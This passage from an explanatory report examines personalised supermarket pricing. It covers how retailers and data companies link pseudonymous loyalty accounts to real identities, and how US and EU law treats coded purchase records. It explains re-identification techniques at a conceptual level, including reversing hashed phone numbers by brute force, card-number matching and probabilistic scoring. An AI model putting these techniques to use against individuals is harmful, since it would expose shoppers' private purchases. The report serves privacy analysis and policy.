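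That promise covers item prices. Instacart says it will continue to offer promotions, discounts and loyalty schemes, including those paid for by brands. It had told the investigators that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Two families can therefore see the same price for a box of cereal and still pay different amounts.

### Laws on personalised pricing

American lawmakers have mainly tried either to make companies disclose personalised prices or to ban them. New York became the first state to require disclosure when it passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in 2025. With some exemptions, companies must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't state which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. It also doesn't show what other shoppers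 pay.

Maryland has gone further with a ban, but *Your rewards card may be spying on you* (2026) reports that it leaves out loyalty programmes. Several other legislatures considered bans in 2025, and Groundwork Collaborative describes how far they had got by the end of that year:

| Where | Proposal | Progress by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Ban on automated individual prices based on personal data or behaviour, with an exemption for loyalty programmes | Introduced in July |
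| California | At first a general ban on using personal information to set prices, later only on grocers using it to raise them | Sponsor postponed it to 2026 |
| Colorado | Ban covering prices and wages | Sponsors asked a committee not to advance it, after industry pressure |
| Georgia | Ban covering prices and wages | Considered |
| Illinois | Ban on surveillance pricing | Considered |
| Pennsylvania | Ban modelled on California's original bill | Introduced |

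An exemption for loyalty programmes makes sense if it protects a discount that every member can have. If it also covers individual discounts, a supermarket can use it to avoid the ban. It could raise the shelf price of bread to £3.30, send Sam a 90p loyalty coupon and send Ruth nothing. Sam would then pay £2.40 and Ruth £3.30, just as if the shop had set them individual prices.

California's narrower proposal has a similar weakness, because it would apply only when a grocer uses personal information to increase a price. Withholding a coupon from Ruth doesn't increase her price, so a regulator would have to show that the grocer had raised the shelf price because it knew who would get coupons.

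The wording of these laws also matters for accounts under a false name. The bill in Congress covers prices based on "behavior" as well as personal data, and "behavior" most naturally includes a purchase history, whether or not the retailer knows whose it is. New York's notice and California's bill refer to personal data or personal information. Laws worded this way protect a shopper such as "Jane Brown" only if their definition includes data tied to a lasting code, as European privacy law does.

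Older laws may also apply to some of these practices. The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition, and in 2022 it pointed to legislative history that included price discrimination "not justified by differences in cost or distribution". It also has guidance against fictitious "original" prices. Groundwork Collaborative suggests that this guidance could apply to a test at one Safeway, where Instacart offered every volunteer a bottle of ketchup for $4.99 but showed them four different original prices between $5.29 and $5.59. A legal case on these grounds wouldn't depend on whether Instacart knew anything about the shoppers.

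## How retailers and data companies attach a name to an account

A supermarket can choose discounts for "Jane Brown" without knowing who she is. If the phone number on her account also appears in a record under the name Ruth Hale, anyone who holds both records can link them with an ordinary database search. The search doesn't require machine learning or any analysis of her purchases, so it works even if the account contains only one.

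### Five links from Jane Brown to Ruth Hale

Ruth joined the loyalty scheme with false details and a new email address. As she goes on using the account, she adds details that are true:

| What Ruth does | Identifier she adds | Where it may already appear with her real name |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by debit card | Card number | An online order she placed with the same chain years ago |
| Asks for a text when an order is ready | Mobile number | Another shop's customer list |
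| Has groceries delivered | Home address | The electoral register |
| Asks for a receipt at her usual email address | Email address | A social network |
| Logs in to the shop's app | Device identifier | Another app on the same phone |

One match is enough to put her name on the whole history, including purchases from before she added the identifier.

Some links identify a person more reliably than others. A home address identifies a household, so the retailer might attach the flatmate's name instead of Ruth's. A debit card usually belongs to one person, but the retailer needs a record that contains both the card number and the name. Her bank has such a record but would not normally hand it over.

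Ruth may add a device identifier to her account without noticing. Harris Teeter, an American supermarket chain, tells customers in *How We Collect Your Information* that it may link a device to their account when they log in, and connect what they do online with what they buy in its shops. Companies can also use such identifiers to match a name to another company's records. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the fertility app Premom had shared users' device and advertising identifiers, allowing outside companies to infer who users were.

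### Why a hashed email is not anonymous

Companies that want to compare customer lists often avoid sending readable email addresses. They send *hashes* instead. A hash is a code that a fixed formula calculates from a piece of text, and the same text always produces the same code. A retailer and a social network can use hashes to find the customers they share:

1. The retailer puts each customer's email address into a standard form, for example all in lower case, and hashes it.
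2. The social network does the same with its users' addresses.
3. The network looks for codes that appear on both lists and connects the retailer's purchases to its own users.

The retailer sends a code calculated from the shopper's address, never the readable address itself. The network can still tell whose purchases it has received, because it calculated the same code from an address it already had.

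In a 2024 statement on hashing, the FTC uses the invented phone number 123-456-7890 as an example. Hashing turns it into a 32-character string beginning "2813448c". The string looks random, but anyone who hashes the number with the same formula gets the same string. The FTC warns companies not to claim that hashing makes personal data anonymous.

People can also reverse many hashes by guessing. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, which allows a billion combinations. A computer that hashes 100 million numbers a second can try them all in ten seconds. Nobody can list every possible email address, but a company can hash the addresses it knows and look for matches. Adding a secret key to each address before hashing stops outsiders from doing this, although anyone with the key can still test guesses.

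A hash can serve as a lasting identifier even if nobody reverses it. In 2015, the FTC brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers' phones in stores. Nomi hashed the number that identifies each phone on a network, but the hash stayed the same on every visit, so the company could recognise a returning phone.

The hardware chain Home Depot matched hashed emails with Facebook in Canada from 2018 until October 2022. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Home Depot of Canada Inc.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2023), a customer who was deleting his Facebook account found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had a record of most of his purchases in Home Depot's shops. He complained to Home Depot, which wrongly told him that it had not shared his information.

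Home Depot sent data to Meta about customers who had asked for an emailed receipt. Each entry contained the hashed email address, the time of the purchase, a transaction number, the amount spent and a broad department such as "lumber" or "paint". Meta matched the emails to Facebook accounts and told Home Depot the total number of sales that followed from adverts. Meta could also use the data for its own purposes, including advertising for other companies.

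Meta couldn't link the purchase to anyone if no Facebook account used the email address, so Ruth's new address would have protected her from this match as long as she had never given it to Facebook. Her usual address would have identified her whatever name she gave at the till.

Similar matching has taken place in Europe. CNIL's *Transfer of data to a social network for advertising purposes* (2026) reports that the French data protection regulator fined a retailer €3.5 million for sending its loyalty members' email addresses or phone numbers to a social network without valid consent. The transfers began in 2018 and affected more than 10.5 million people. CNIL didn't name the retailer, but the sports chain Intersport confirmed that it was the company, according to SGI Europe. Intersport said that it had never sold customers' data and had used the advertising service "without releasing the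 data". Even if Intersport sent only hashes of the contact details, the network had to recognise the members to show them the adverts.

### How often a card number finds the right account

The long-running study of families around Bristol has now carried out the linkage that Skatova and Boyd planned, with participants' consent. Burgess, Mummé and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Shopping Transaction Data into the Avon Longitudinal Study*, report how many people remained at each stage:

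| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invited by email | 6,170 |
| Responded positively | 511 |
| Gave details of at least one loyalty card | 457 |
| Agreed to share Sainsbury's records | 258 or 263 |
| Sainsbury's records linked | 244 |

The paper gives two figures for the number of people who agreed, 258 and 263. The match rate is 94.6% with 258, which is the rate the researchers report, and 92.8% with 263. Only 4% of the people invited ended up in the dataset, mainly because most did not respond. The researchers don't know how many of those people had a loyalty card.

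The researchers sent Sainsbury's each participant's card number and the name on the card, though that name could be false. The match rate therefore measures how reliably a retailer can find an account when the account holder provides these details. An outsider would have to obtain the card number first, for instance from a leak or a discarded receipt.

A successful link revealed, on average, 280 recorded shopping trips over 5.6 years of card use. Only 252 of the 658,375 items listed in the file had "gluten free" in the product name, so a shopper with Ruth's diet would stand out. The researchers call the transactions anonymised, but the file is pseudonymous, because each participant's ID number connects their purchases to decades of health and family records.

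### Joining accounts through a payment card

A payment card can connect purchases that a customer has tried to keep apart. In 2015, Mastercard applied for a patent on ways to do this for shops. St. Lawrence, Veraart and colleagues (2016), in *Data Enhancement Analysis with Respect to Merchants' Customer Loyalty Accounts*, propose three uses of the card number:

- **Merging duplicate accounts.** If Ruth used the same debit card with an old account in her own name and with the Jane Brown account, the system could combine the two.
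- **Adding unscanned purchases.** If she buys a pregnancy test without scanning her loyalty card but pays with that debit card, the system could add the purchase to her account.
- **Profiling people who never joined.** The system could group all the purchases made with one payment card into a "pseudo-loyalty-account".

The first use would reveal Ruth's name to a retailer that already held the old account. The second would expose the sensitive purchases she tries to hide by not scanning her loyalty card, unless she paid cash. All three uses require only a search for identical card numbers.

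The inventors intended the system to work on data without names, and they note that the shop and Mastercard might never learn who the people in the third group are. The application describes a proposal and doesn't show whether Mastercard went on to use it. The company now sells "enriched customer files" for loyalty schemes through its *Customer Data Enhancement* service, which may or may not use the proposed method.

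### Scoring matches when the card number is missing

The same application describes what to do when the shop's file and the card network's file have no customer code in common. The system compares the time, place and amount of each purchase, along with how often the customer shops. It then gives every pair of records a score:

score = ½ × [(1/m) Σ 1/aᵢ + (1/n) Σ 1/bⱼ]

Here m is the number of purchases in the loyalty record, and n is the number of payments in the card record. For each purchase that matches, aᵢ is the number of card records it fits, and for each payment that matches, bⱼ is the number of loyalty records it fits. A purchase that fits few records therefore counts for more. The example below gives purchases with no match in the pair a value of zero. This is the natural reading of the application, although its summary of the calculation doesn't state it explicitly.

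Ruth's loyalty record has three purchases from March, one of them paid in cash, so her card record has two payments at the chain. The first card purchase fits only her card record. The second also fits the record of a stranger who spent the same amount at the same time without scanning a loyalty card. From the shop's side, Ruth's score is (1 + ½ + 0)/3, or 50%. From the card network's side, both payments fit only her loyalty record, so the score is 100%, and the average of the two is 75%. If the stranger made four payments at the chain that month and only one fits Ruth's loyalty record, the stranger's score is about 21%, the average of 17% and 25%.

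This is *probabilistic matching*, which estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person. The calculation uses only counting and averaging, with no trained model. Some versions would reject completely certain matches to avoid revealing a customer's identity, but could still accept a match just short of certain.

Researchers have used a similar method on real loyalty cards. The USDA Economic Research Service's *On the Accuracy of Nielsen Homescan Data* compares a retailer's records with the purchases that households scanned at home for a research panel. The researchers obtained the retailer's transactions for the stores and dates the households had reported. They then used what they call a simple algorithm to find the matching trips, which let them connect households to loyalty card numbers.

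### Where machine learning enters

An identity-matching company can also combine different kinds of evidence. The usual statistical approach is to estimate how much more likely each detail is to match when two records belong to the same person than when they belong to different people. In the invented example below, the company compares the Jane Brown account with a record for Ruth Hale in a database of 10 million people.

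| Detail | Chance of agreeing, same person | Chance of agreeing, different people | Result | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home postcode | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Agrees | × 900,000 |
| Name | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | Differs | × 0.05 |
| Phone model | 80% | 2% | Agrees | × 40 |
| Phone near the shop at the time of a purchase | 50% | 0.1% | Agrees | × 500 |

Before looking at any details, the odds that Ruth's record is the right one are about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying these odds by all four factors gives 90 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. The false name lowers the odds by a factor of 20, but the other details outweigh it.

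The 99% could be far too high, because people who live together share many details. Ruth's flatmate has the same postcode. If the two also have the same phone model and went to the shop together, this evidence fits both of them equally well.

Machine learning can improve on fixed factors. A company can train a model on pairs of records that it knows belong together, such as those from two devices on which a customer has logged in to the same account. The model can learn not to count both a shared postcode and a shared home internet connection in full, because they are largely the same evidence. It can also use shopping habits, as Tournier and de Montjoye's model did with groceries, or recognise the same address written in different ways.

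The training examples may make such a model worse at recognising someone like Ruth. If nearly all the known pairs come from customers who gave their real names, the model may learn that a different name almost rules out a match. A company would have to test the model on accounts with false names to find out whether this happens.

A trained model adds little when an exact phone number or card number is available. It matters more when a customer has avoided such obvious links, but no published test cited here measures how many of these customers a retailer's model can identify.

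### Kroger and its household codes

Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, ties more than 95% of its transactions to a loyalty card, according to Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* (2025). Its subsidiary 84.51° analyses the data, runs the loyalty schemes and sells services to brands. The Markup's *Forget Milk and Eggs* (2023) says this in-house data business sets Kroger apart from larger competitors such as Walmart.

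Kroger (2025) says in its privacy notice that it links a purchase to the shopper or the household when the shopper enters a loyalty number or an "Alternate ID". It may collect information from devices it has linked to either, and it adds data from advertising companies, public databases and "data enrichment providers". In some Texas shops it may also use facial recognition, which it says is for security and preventing crime.

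Kroger can recognise a customer without relying on a name. When Californians ask to see their data, the company may check two or three details against its records, such as the loyalty number, the phone number, and the date and amount of the last purchase. For the Jane Brown account, any of these would identify the owner better than the name.

The match can also happen outside Kroger. According to the notice, Kroger sold or shared Californians' identifiers and purchase information with "identity resolution providers" in the previous 12 months. These companies link records belonging to the same person or household. If one of them received the phone number from the Jane Brown account and already had it under Ruth Hale, it could supply the missing name. Customers can opt out of this selling and sharing.

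Consumer Reports obtained the 62-page file of one Kroger customer, Hazem Salem of Oregon. Kroger told him it might have sent his information to more than 50 companies, including two tobacco companies and a large data broker. Kroger says the tobacco companies buy "limited point of sale data" for discounts.

The file had the right name but recorded Salem as a woman in a household of two, with a high-school education and an income of about $66,000. He is a married father in a family of three, with a university degree and a six-figure income. One file can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a company can identify a customer correctly and still infer the wrong traits.

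Tesco also adds outside data to its loyalty records, so it too can check an account's details. But it keeps purchase information for at most seven years, while Kroger keeps information linked to a loyalty account for as long as the person remains a customer.

### What advertisers receive

Many large grocers and pharmacies now run *retail media networks*, which sell adverts aimed at people based on what they have bought. Consumer Reports cites an investment bank's estimate that Kroger's network made $527 million in profit in 2024.

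Suppose a bakery wants to reach people who buy its competitors' gluten-free bread. The retailer selects these households from its loyalty records, and a matching service translates their codes into identifiers used by an advertising platform. The platform shows the households the adverts, and the retailer then checks its till records to see who bought the bakery's bread. In *Bring over 62 million U.S. households into the room with you*, 84.51° offers advertising of this kind on Facebook, Pinterest and the streaming platform Roku. Kroger's purchase-based audiences are also available through Yahoo, which uses its own identifier, ConnectID, according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger collaborates with Yahoo on targeted ads*.

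The bakery may see only totals, but the platform has to know which accounts or devices should receive the advert. If the platform also knows what the audience has in common, it can infer that Ruth probably buys gluten-free bread without seeing a receipt.

Some brands get much more detailed data. Through a service called the Collaborative Cloud, 84.51° has offered them 2 billion transactions a year from nearly 60 million households. Supply Chain Dive reports that the transaction records are unaggregated and carry an "anonymized, persistent household ID", so they are pseudonymous.

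A brand that runs a cashback offer could attempt a matching attack on this data, because customers may send in their names with photos of their receipts. Kroger says it prohibits recipients of such data from re-identifying anyone, so this attack would break the brand's agreement.

### What a clean room protects

A *data clean room* is an online service in which two companies can analyse their combined data under agreed rules. PPC Land's *FTC warns data clean rooms not a privacy silver bullet* gives the example of a newspaper and a grocery shop that want to know whether the newspaper's adverts work. Each uploads its customer records, and the service matches them, perhaps by hashed email. If 6,000 of the shared customers saw a coffee advert and 300 of them bought the coffee, the newspaper could learn that 5% bought the coffee without seeing anyone's shopping.

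The rules the companies choose determine whether it receives only that figure. The companies could require a minimum number of people behind each result, or let one side export a list of matched customers. The FTC warned in November 2024 that most clean-room services do not preserve privacy by default.

Clean rooms also don't prevent the matching itself. Snowflake (2024), a cloud data company, published a design that uses an identity service from the data company LiveRamp to connect records of customers and households. The combined records carry codes instead of names, and companies share information through the clean room only after this step. With strict rules, the newspaper would never see Ruth's groceries, but the supermarket's system could already have joined the Jane Brown account to Ruth's other records.

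## When the law treats purchase records as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to *personal data*, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If Ruth Hale's purchase history is personal data, any company that uses it needs a legal ground, and Ruth can ask to see it or have it deleted. If it is anonymous, she loses those rights, and the GDPR doesn't restrict what the company does with it. Companies that share coded purchases therefore have a strong reason to call them anonymous.

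### What counts as identifying someone

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if the company or someone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Anyone applying this test must consider objective factors such as the cost and time needed to identify someone, the technology available and how it is developing.

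The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how it interprets this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace an opinion from 2014.

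The EDPB interprets identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the draft's examples, several websites send an advertising company codes based on visitors' devices, and the company uses the codes to choose adverts. The visitors are identifiable to the company even though it has no names or email addresses. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that chooses coupons for "Jane Brown" based on her purchases has identified her, even if it never learns that she is Ruth.

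Data can be anonymous even if identification is theoretically possible, as long as the likelihood is insignificant in practice. This may be because identification would be impossible, be illegal or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB adds that a company can't rely on a legal ban if there is good evidence that people ignore it. A contract counts for less than a ban because the parties can change or disregard it. Kroger's rule that recipients must not re-identify its customers would therefore not be enough to make its household records anonymous.

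### How a file can become personal data again

A file's legal status can change even if its contents don't, because the test depends on cost, time and technology. Suppose a research institute holds coded purchase histories from one supermarket, and the only outsiders who might identify anyone have receipts from another chain. Matching the two chains' product descriptions by hand would take them weeks, which could be disproportionate effort to identify one shopper. If an LLM agent can later do it in an hour for a few dollars, the effort is no longer disproportionate. The EDPB says that such data should again count as personal once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and that the organisation using the data then becomes accountable for it. It therefore recommends periodic checks.

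A leak can suddenly have the same effect, for instance if hackers publish the names that match the card numbers in a coded file.

The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identification. But it notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary computers, and that the remaining difficulty is often getting the additional information. Simple matching already took little time or money for anyone with receipts from the same supermarket, so reducing these further with AI makes no legal difference there. AI is most likely to change the legal status of files that were safe only because the clues were scattered or hard to compare.

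### Three criteria applied to one extract

The three questions in the 2014 opinion were whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The 2026 draft reworks them as the criteria No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A company can apply the criteria in a simplified way that ignores differences between the people who might hold the data, or it can consider each holder separately.

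An example extract covers a year of purchases by 100,000 loyalty members. Each row has a project code, the day and hour, the shop and one product. Ruth is participant 20417. The simplified approach gives the following results.

The No Record Isolation test requires that no combination of values in the data be unique to one person. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the file known to relate to the same individual, so all of participant 20417's rows form a single record. Almost no two members will have bought the same products at the same shops and times all year, so the extract fails the test.

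The extract also fails No Linkage. The EDPB considers this criterion likely to be met if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it doesn't correlate with similar information about the same person. Ruth's bank records her card payments, and her flatmate has her old grocery orders. The orders cover a different year, but shopping habits carry over, as the Instacart experiment showed. Tournier and de Montjoye argue that regulators applying the 2014 version of this criterion need to account for such profiling attacks.

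No Inference is the most technical of the three. An inference violates it only if that inference is about an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on that person's own data. To check the last condition, the EDPB suggests removing Ruth's purchases from the original data and anonymising the rest in the same way. If someone can draw the same conclusion about Ruth from this version as from the anonymised full data, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general.

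Suppose the supermarket publishes a finding that 70% of members who buy gluten-free bread every week live with someone who has coeliac disease. A colleague who has seen Ruth's shopping might apply this to her, but the figure would be practically the same without her purchases, so the finding meets the criterion. If the colleague instead finds her record in the extract and sees a pregnancy test in it, they learn something they could not have learned from the extract without her rows, so the extract fails this criterion too.

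The comparison resembles the one behind differential privacy, so figures published with a small ε should do well on this criterion. The comparison also determines how the law treats models that predict traits. In another of the draft's examples, a bank uses anonymised data on past loans to predict that a new applicant will fail to repay. The past data can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in it, but the prediction is about an identifiable person. If a retailer used a model trained on other people's purchases to label Ruth as probably diabetic, the label would be personal data whether or not it was right.

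Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, so the company has to check whether the failure would let someone single out a real person. The EDPB does not consider an attack effective if, for example, the attacker correctly infers one employee's salary from a large dataset but can't tell which of the inferences is correct. The Instacart model doesn't have this weakness, because its confidence score shows which matches to trust. Anonymisation also has to work for everyone in the file. If it fails for a few shoppers with unusual habits and the company doesn't separate their records from the rest, the whole file counts as containing personal data.

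### The EDPS v SRB judgment

The criteria are more complicated when different organisations hold the same file. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). It concerned comments about a failed bank, but its reasoning also applies to coded purchases.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it intervened at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They proved their identity, then submitted comments through an online form. Each comment received a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the effects of the intervention. Deloitte could see the codes, but only the SRB could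 link the comments to the people who wrote them.

The SRB had not told the participants that Deloitte would receive their comments, and some of them complained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to tell people who would receive their personal data. The SRB argued that the comments weren't personal data once they reached Deloitte. The EU's General Court partly agreed in 2023 and annulled the EDPS's decision.

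On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), lists three findings:

- A person's opinion relates to that person, so the EDPS didn't have to analyse the content, purpose and effects of each comment to show a link.
- Coded data are not always personal data for everyone. Coding may prevent a recipient from identifying people whom the sender can still identify.
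- The duty to inform people about recipients depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The SRB knew who everyone was at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whatever the data would be in Deloitte's hands.

The SRB therefore lost on its duty to inform people, but the court rejected the strict view that coded data stay personal for everyone as long as someone has the key.

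In *Between Nuance and Caution*, the legal scholar Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) sets out the two conditions under which data stop being personal for a recipient like Deloitte. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding, and the coding must in fact prevent it from identifying people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. If nobody can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for the transfer and for everything the recipient does with them afterwards. She concludes that whoever claims the data are anonymous apparently has to show that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out.

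These conditions would be much harder to meet for a loyalty extract than for the comments. Every comment had its own code, and the SRB had removed duplicates, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether one person or several had made the same point. In the extract, one code links a whole year of Ruth's shopping, which gives a recipient far more to cross-check.

### The same extract in different hands

Under this reasoning, the extract's status depends on who has it. The table applies the judgment and the EDPB's draft to four possible holders.

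| Holder | What the holder can do | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The supermarket | Look up participant 20417 with the key | Personal data |
| An agency that analyses the extract on the supermarket's instructions | Nothing without the key | Personal data, because the supermarket's position counts |
| A brand with names and receipts from a cashback offer | Match the receipts to the extract | Personal data |
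| A university team that works independently and has no other purchase records | Search public sources | Possibly anonymous |

The rule in the second row prevents a company from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing its analysis. The UK's data protection regulator takes the same approach, according to Stalla-Bourdillon. In its guidance, the regulator considers the recipient's own position only if the recipient isn't working for the sender or jointly with it.

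Whether the extract is personal data for the university team also depends on who might get it later. If the team is reasonably likely to pass it to the brand in the third row, the EDPB would regard it as personal data for the team too. The team also has to consider that thieves or its own dishonest employees might take the data. Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the court for focusing on the expected recipient and neglecting people who might get the data without permission.

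The draft gives an example of how an organisation might deal with that risk. A research institute has a table of medical records with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute assumes that the table could leak over the years despite strong security. It reasons that an outsider could learn a patient's diagnosis only if they knew the patient was in the table, and that nobody likely to obtain the table would know this.

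That argument is weak for loyalty data because it is easy to find out who has a card. Sharing only a secret sample of members would restore some doubt about whether a target is in the data, but a model like the Instacart one can account for the chance that the target is missing.

Even if the extract is anonymous for the university, the supermarket must tell its members who will receive their data. It also needs a legal ground for anonymising the purchase records, because the EDPB treats anonymisation itself as a use of personal data. The EDPB adds that companies shouldn't call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people can still be identified from it.

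### Should the holder's situation matter?

Supporters of a risk-based test argue that how the law treats data should depend on what a data holder can realistically do. The university team can't answer Ruth's request for her data if it doesn't know which record is hers, so treating the extract as personal data could add paperwork without giving her much protection. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the Court of Justice similarly reasoned that part of the law's wording would have no practical effect if coded data were always personal for everyone.

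Some critics go further and blame the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that data protection authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and predicts that they will read any new exemptions just as narrowly.

The EDPS, by contrast, told the court that the perspective of the controller, here the SRB, should come first. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) called it "wholly artificial" to separate the SRB's view of the data from Deloitte's, since both organisations used the comments for the same purpose. This position has a practical advantage for shoppers, because once a recipient treats records as anonymous, a shopper like Ruth can't find out what it does with them, and regulators have less reason to check whether they really are anonymous.

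Tournier and de Montjoye base their objection on their Instacart results, which weaken the argument that coded behavioural records are too sparse to need regulating. The EDPB also expects identification to work best on individual records with many details, and a loyalty extract fits that description well.

Much of the disagreement is about how to handle uncertainty over what other information a recipient has or could get. Stalla-Bourdillon suggests deciding this according to the possible harm. If recipients could harm people by profiling them or taking action against them, data that distinguish one person from another should not count as anonymous. In less dangerous settings, the assessment should also consider whether anyone could get the information needed to identify people.

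For long purchase histories, the evidence supports the stricter side whenever the recipient is a company with its own customers, such as a brand, bank or advertising platform, because it usually has information that makes matching easy. The risk-based side has a better case for a locked research environment, where the team can't bring in other purchase records or take the extract out. Even there, calling the extract personal data would not end the research. The Bristol study treats its coded histories as potentially identifiable and still uses them.

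### The proposal to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules that would have added a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under that paragraph, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could.

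This went further than the court had. Under the proposal, data would also not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify people. The university in the example above could then have treated the extract as anonymous even if it planned to send it to the brand, but the brand would have had to follow the GDPR once it received the data.

The EDPB and EDPS criticised the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026, as Kaufmann (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". By the end of that month, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had removed the change from its draft.

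The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work on the package, also opposes changing the definition. The GDPR's definition therefore remains unchanged as of early December 2026, and the Commission's version has little chance of returning.

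Guidance from regulators will therefore matter more. Besides the anonymisation draft, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. It was still working on them in February 2026, when it published the results of a meeting with 115 companies, campaigners, academics and others, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). Under the pseudonymisation draft, data do not become anonymous just because a company deletes the key to its codes, since someone may still be able to identify people from the records themselves.

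### California and Virginia

American states have no single equivalent of recital 26, but Tournier and de Montjoye describe the definitions in California's privacy act and in a Virginia bill that later became law as similar to it. Both laws combine a test of the data with promises from the company that holds the data.

The California Consumer Privacy Act uses the term "deidentified" for information that nobody can reasonably use to infer things about a particular consumer or link to one. The company that holds the data must also do three things:

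1. Take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the data with a consumer or household.
2. Promise publicly to keep the data deidentified and not to try to re-identify anyone, except to test whether its own protection works.
3. Require everyone who receives the data to follow the same rules by contract.

In California, a company that secretly re-identified Ruth would break its public promise, which gives regulators something definite to enforce. In the EU, the same promise would be only one factor in deciding whether identification was likely. But California's rule also depends on the data itself. If a brand could reasonably link participant 20417 to a customer on its own list, the extract wouldn't qualify as deidentified, even if the brand promised not to try.

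California law treats an account in a false name like any other. The act's definition of personal information covers purchase histories, customer numbers and "unique pseudonyms" that can reasonably be linked to a consumer or household. It would cover both the Jane Brown account and a record that mixed Ruth's shopping with her flatmate's.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, passed in 2021, treats pseudonymous data as a separate category of personal data. Consumers lose the rights to see, correct, delete or obtain a copy of such data if the company keeps the identifying information separately, under controls that prevent the company itself from accessing it. A supermarket's ordinary loyalty database wouldn't qualify, because staff and software use the card number and customer details together every day. A coded copy for its analysts might qualify, and Ruth would then have no right to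 see it. She could still opt out of the sale of her data and of targeted advertising.

The two states also differ on how a shop may treat a loyalty member who uses these rights. Virginia generally forbids companies from penalising such customers, but allows different prices when the offer is related to a genuine loyalty programme that the customer joined voluntarily. California also allows loyalty programmes, but a price difference that depends on a customer's data must be reasonably related to the data's value to the business. A supermarket that earned $20 a year from sharing a typical member's purchases would struggle to justify taking away $300 of discounts from a member who told it to stop sharing.
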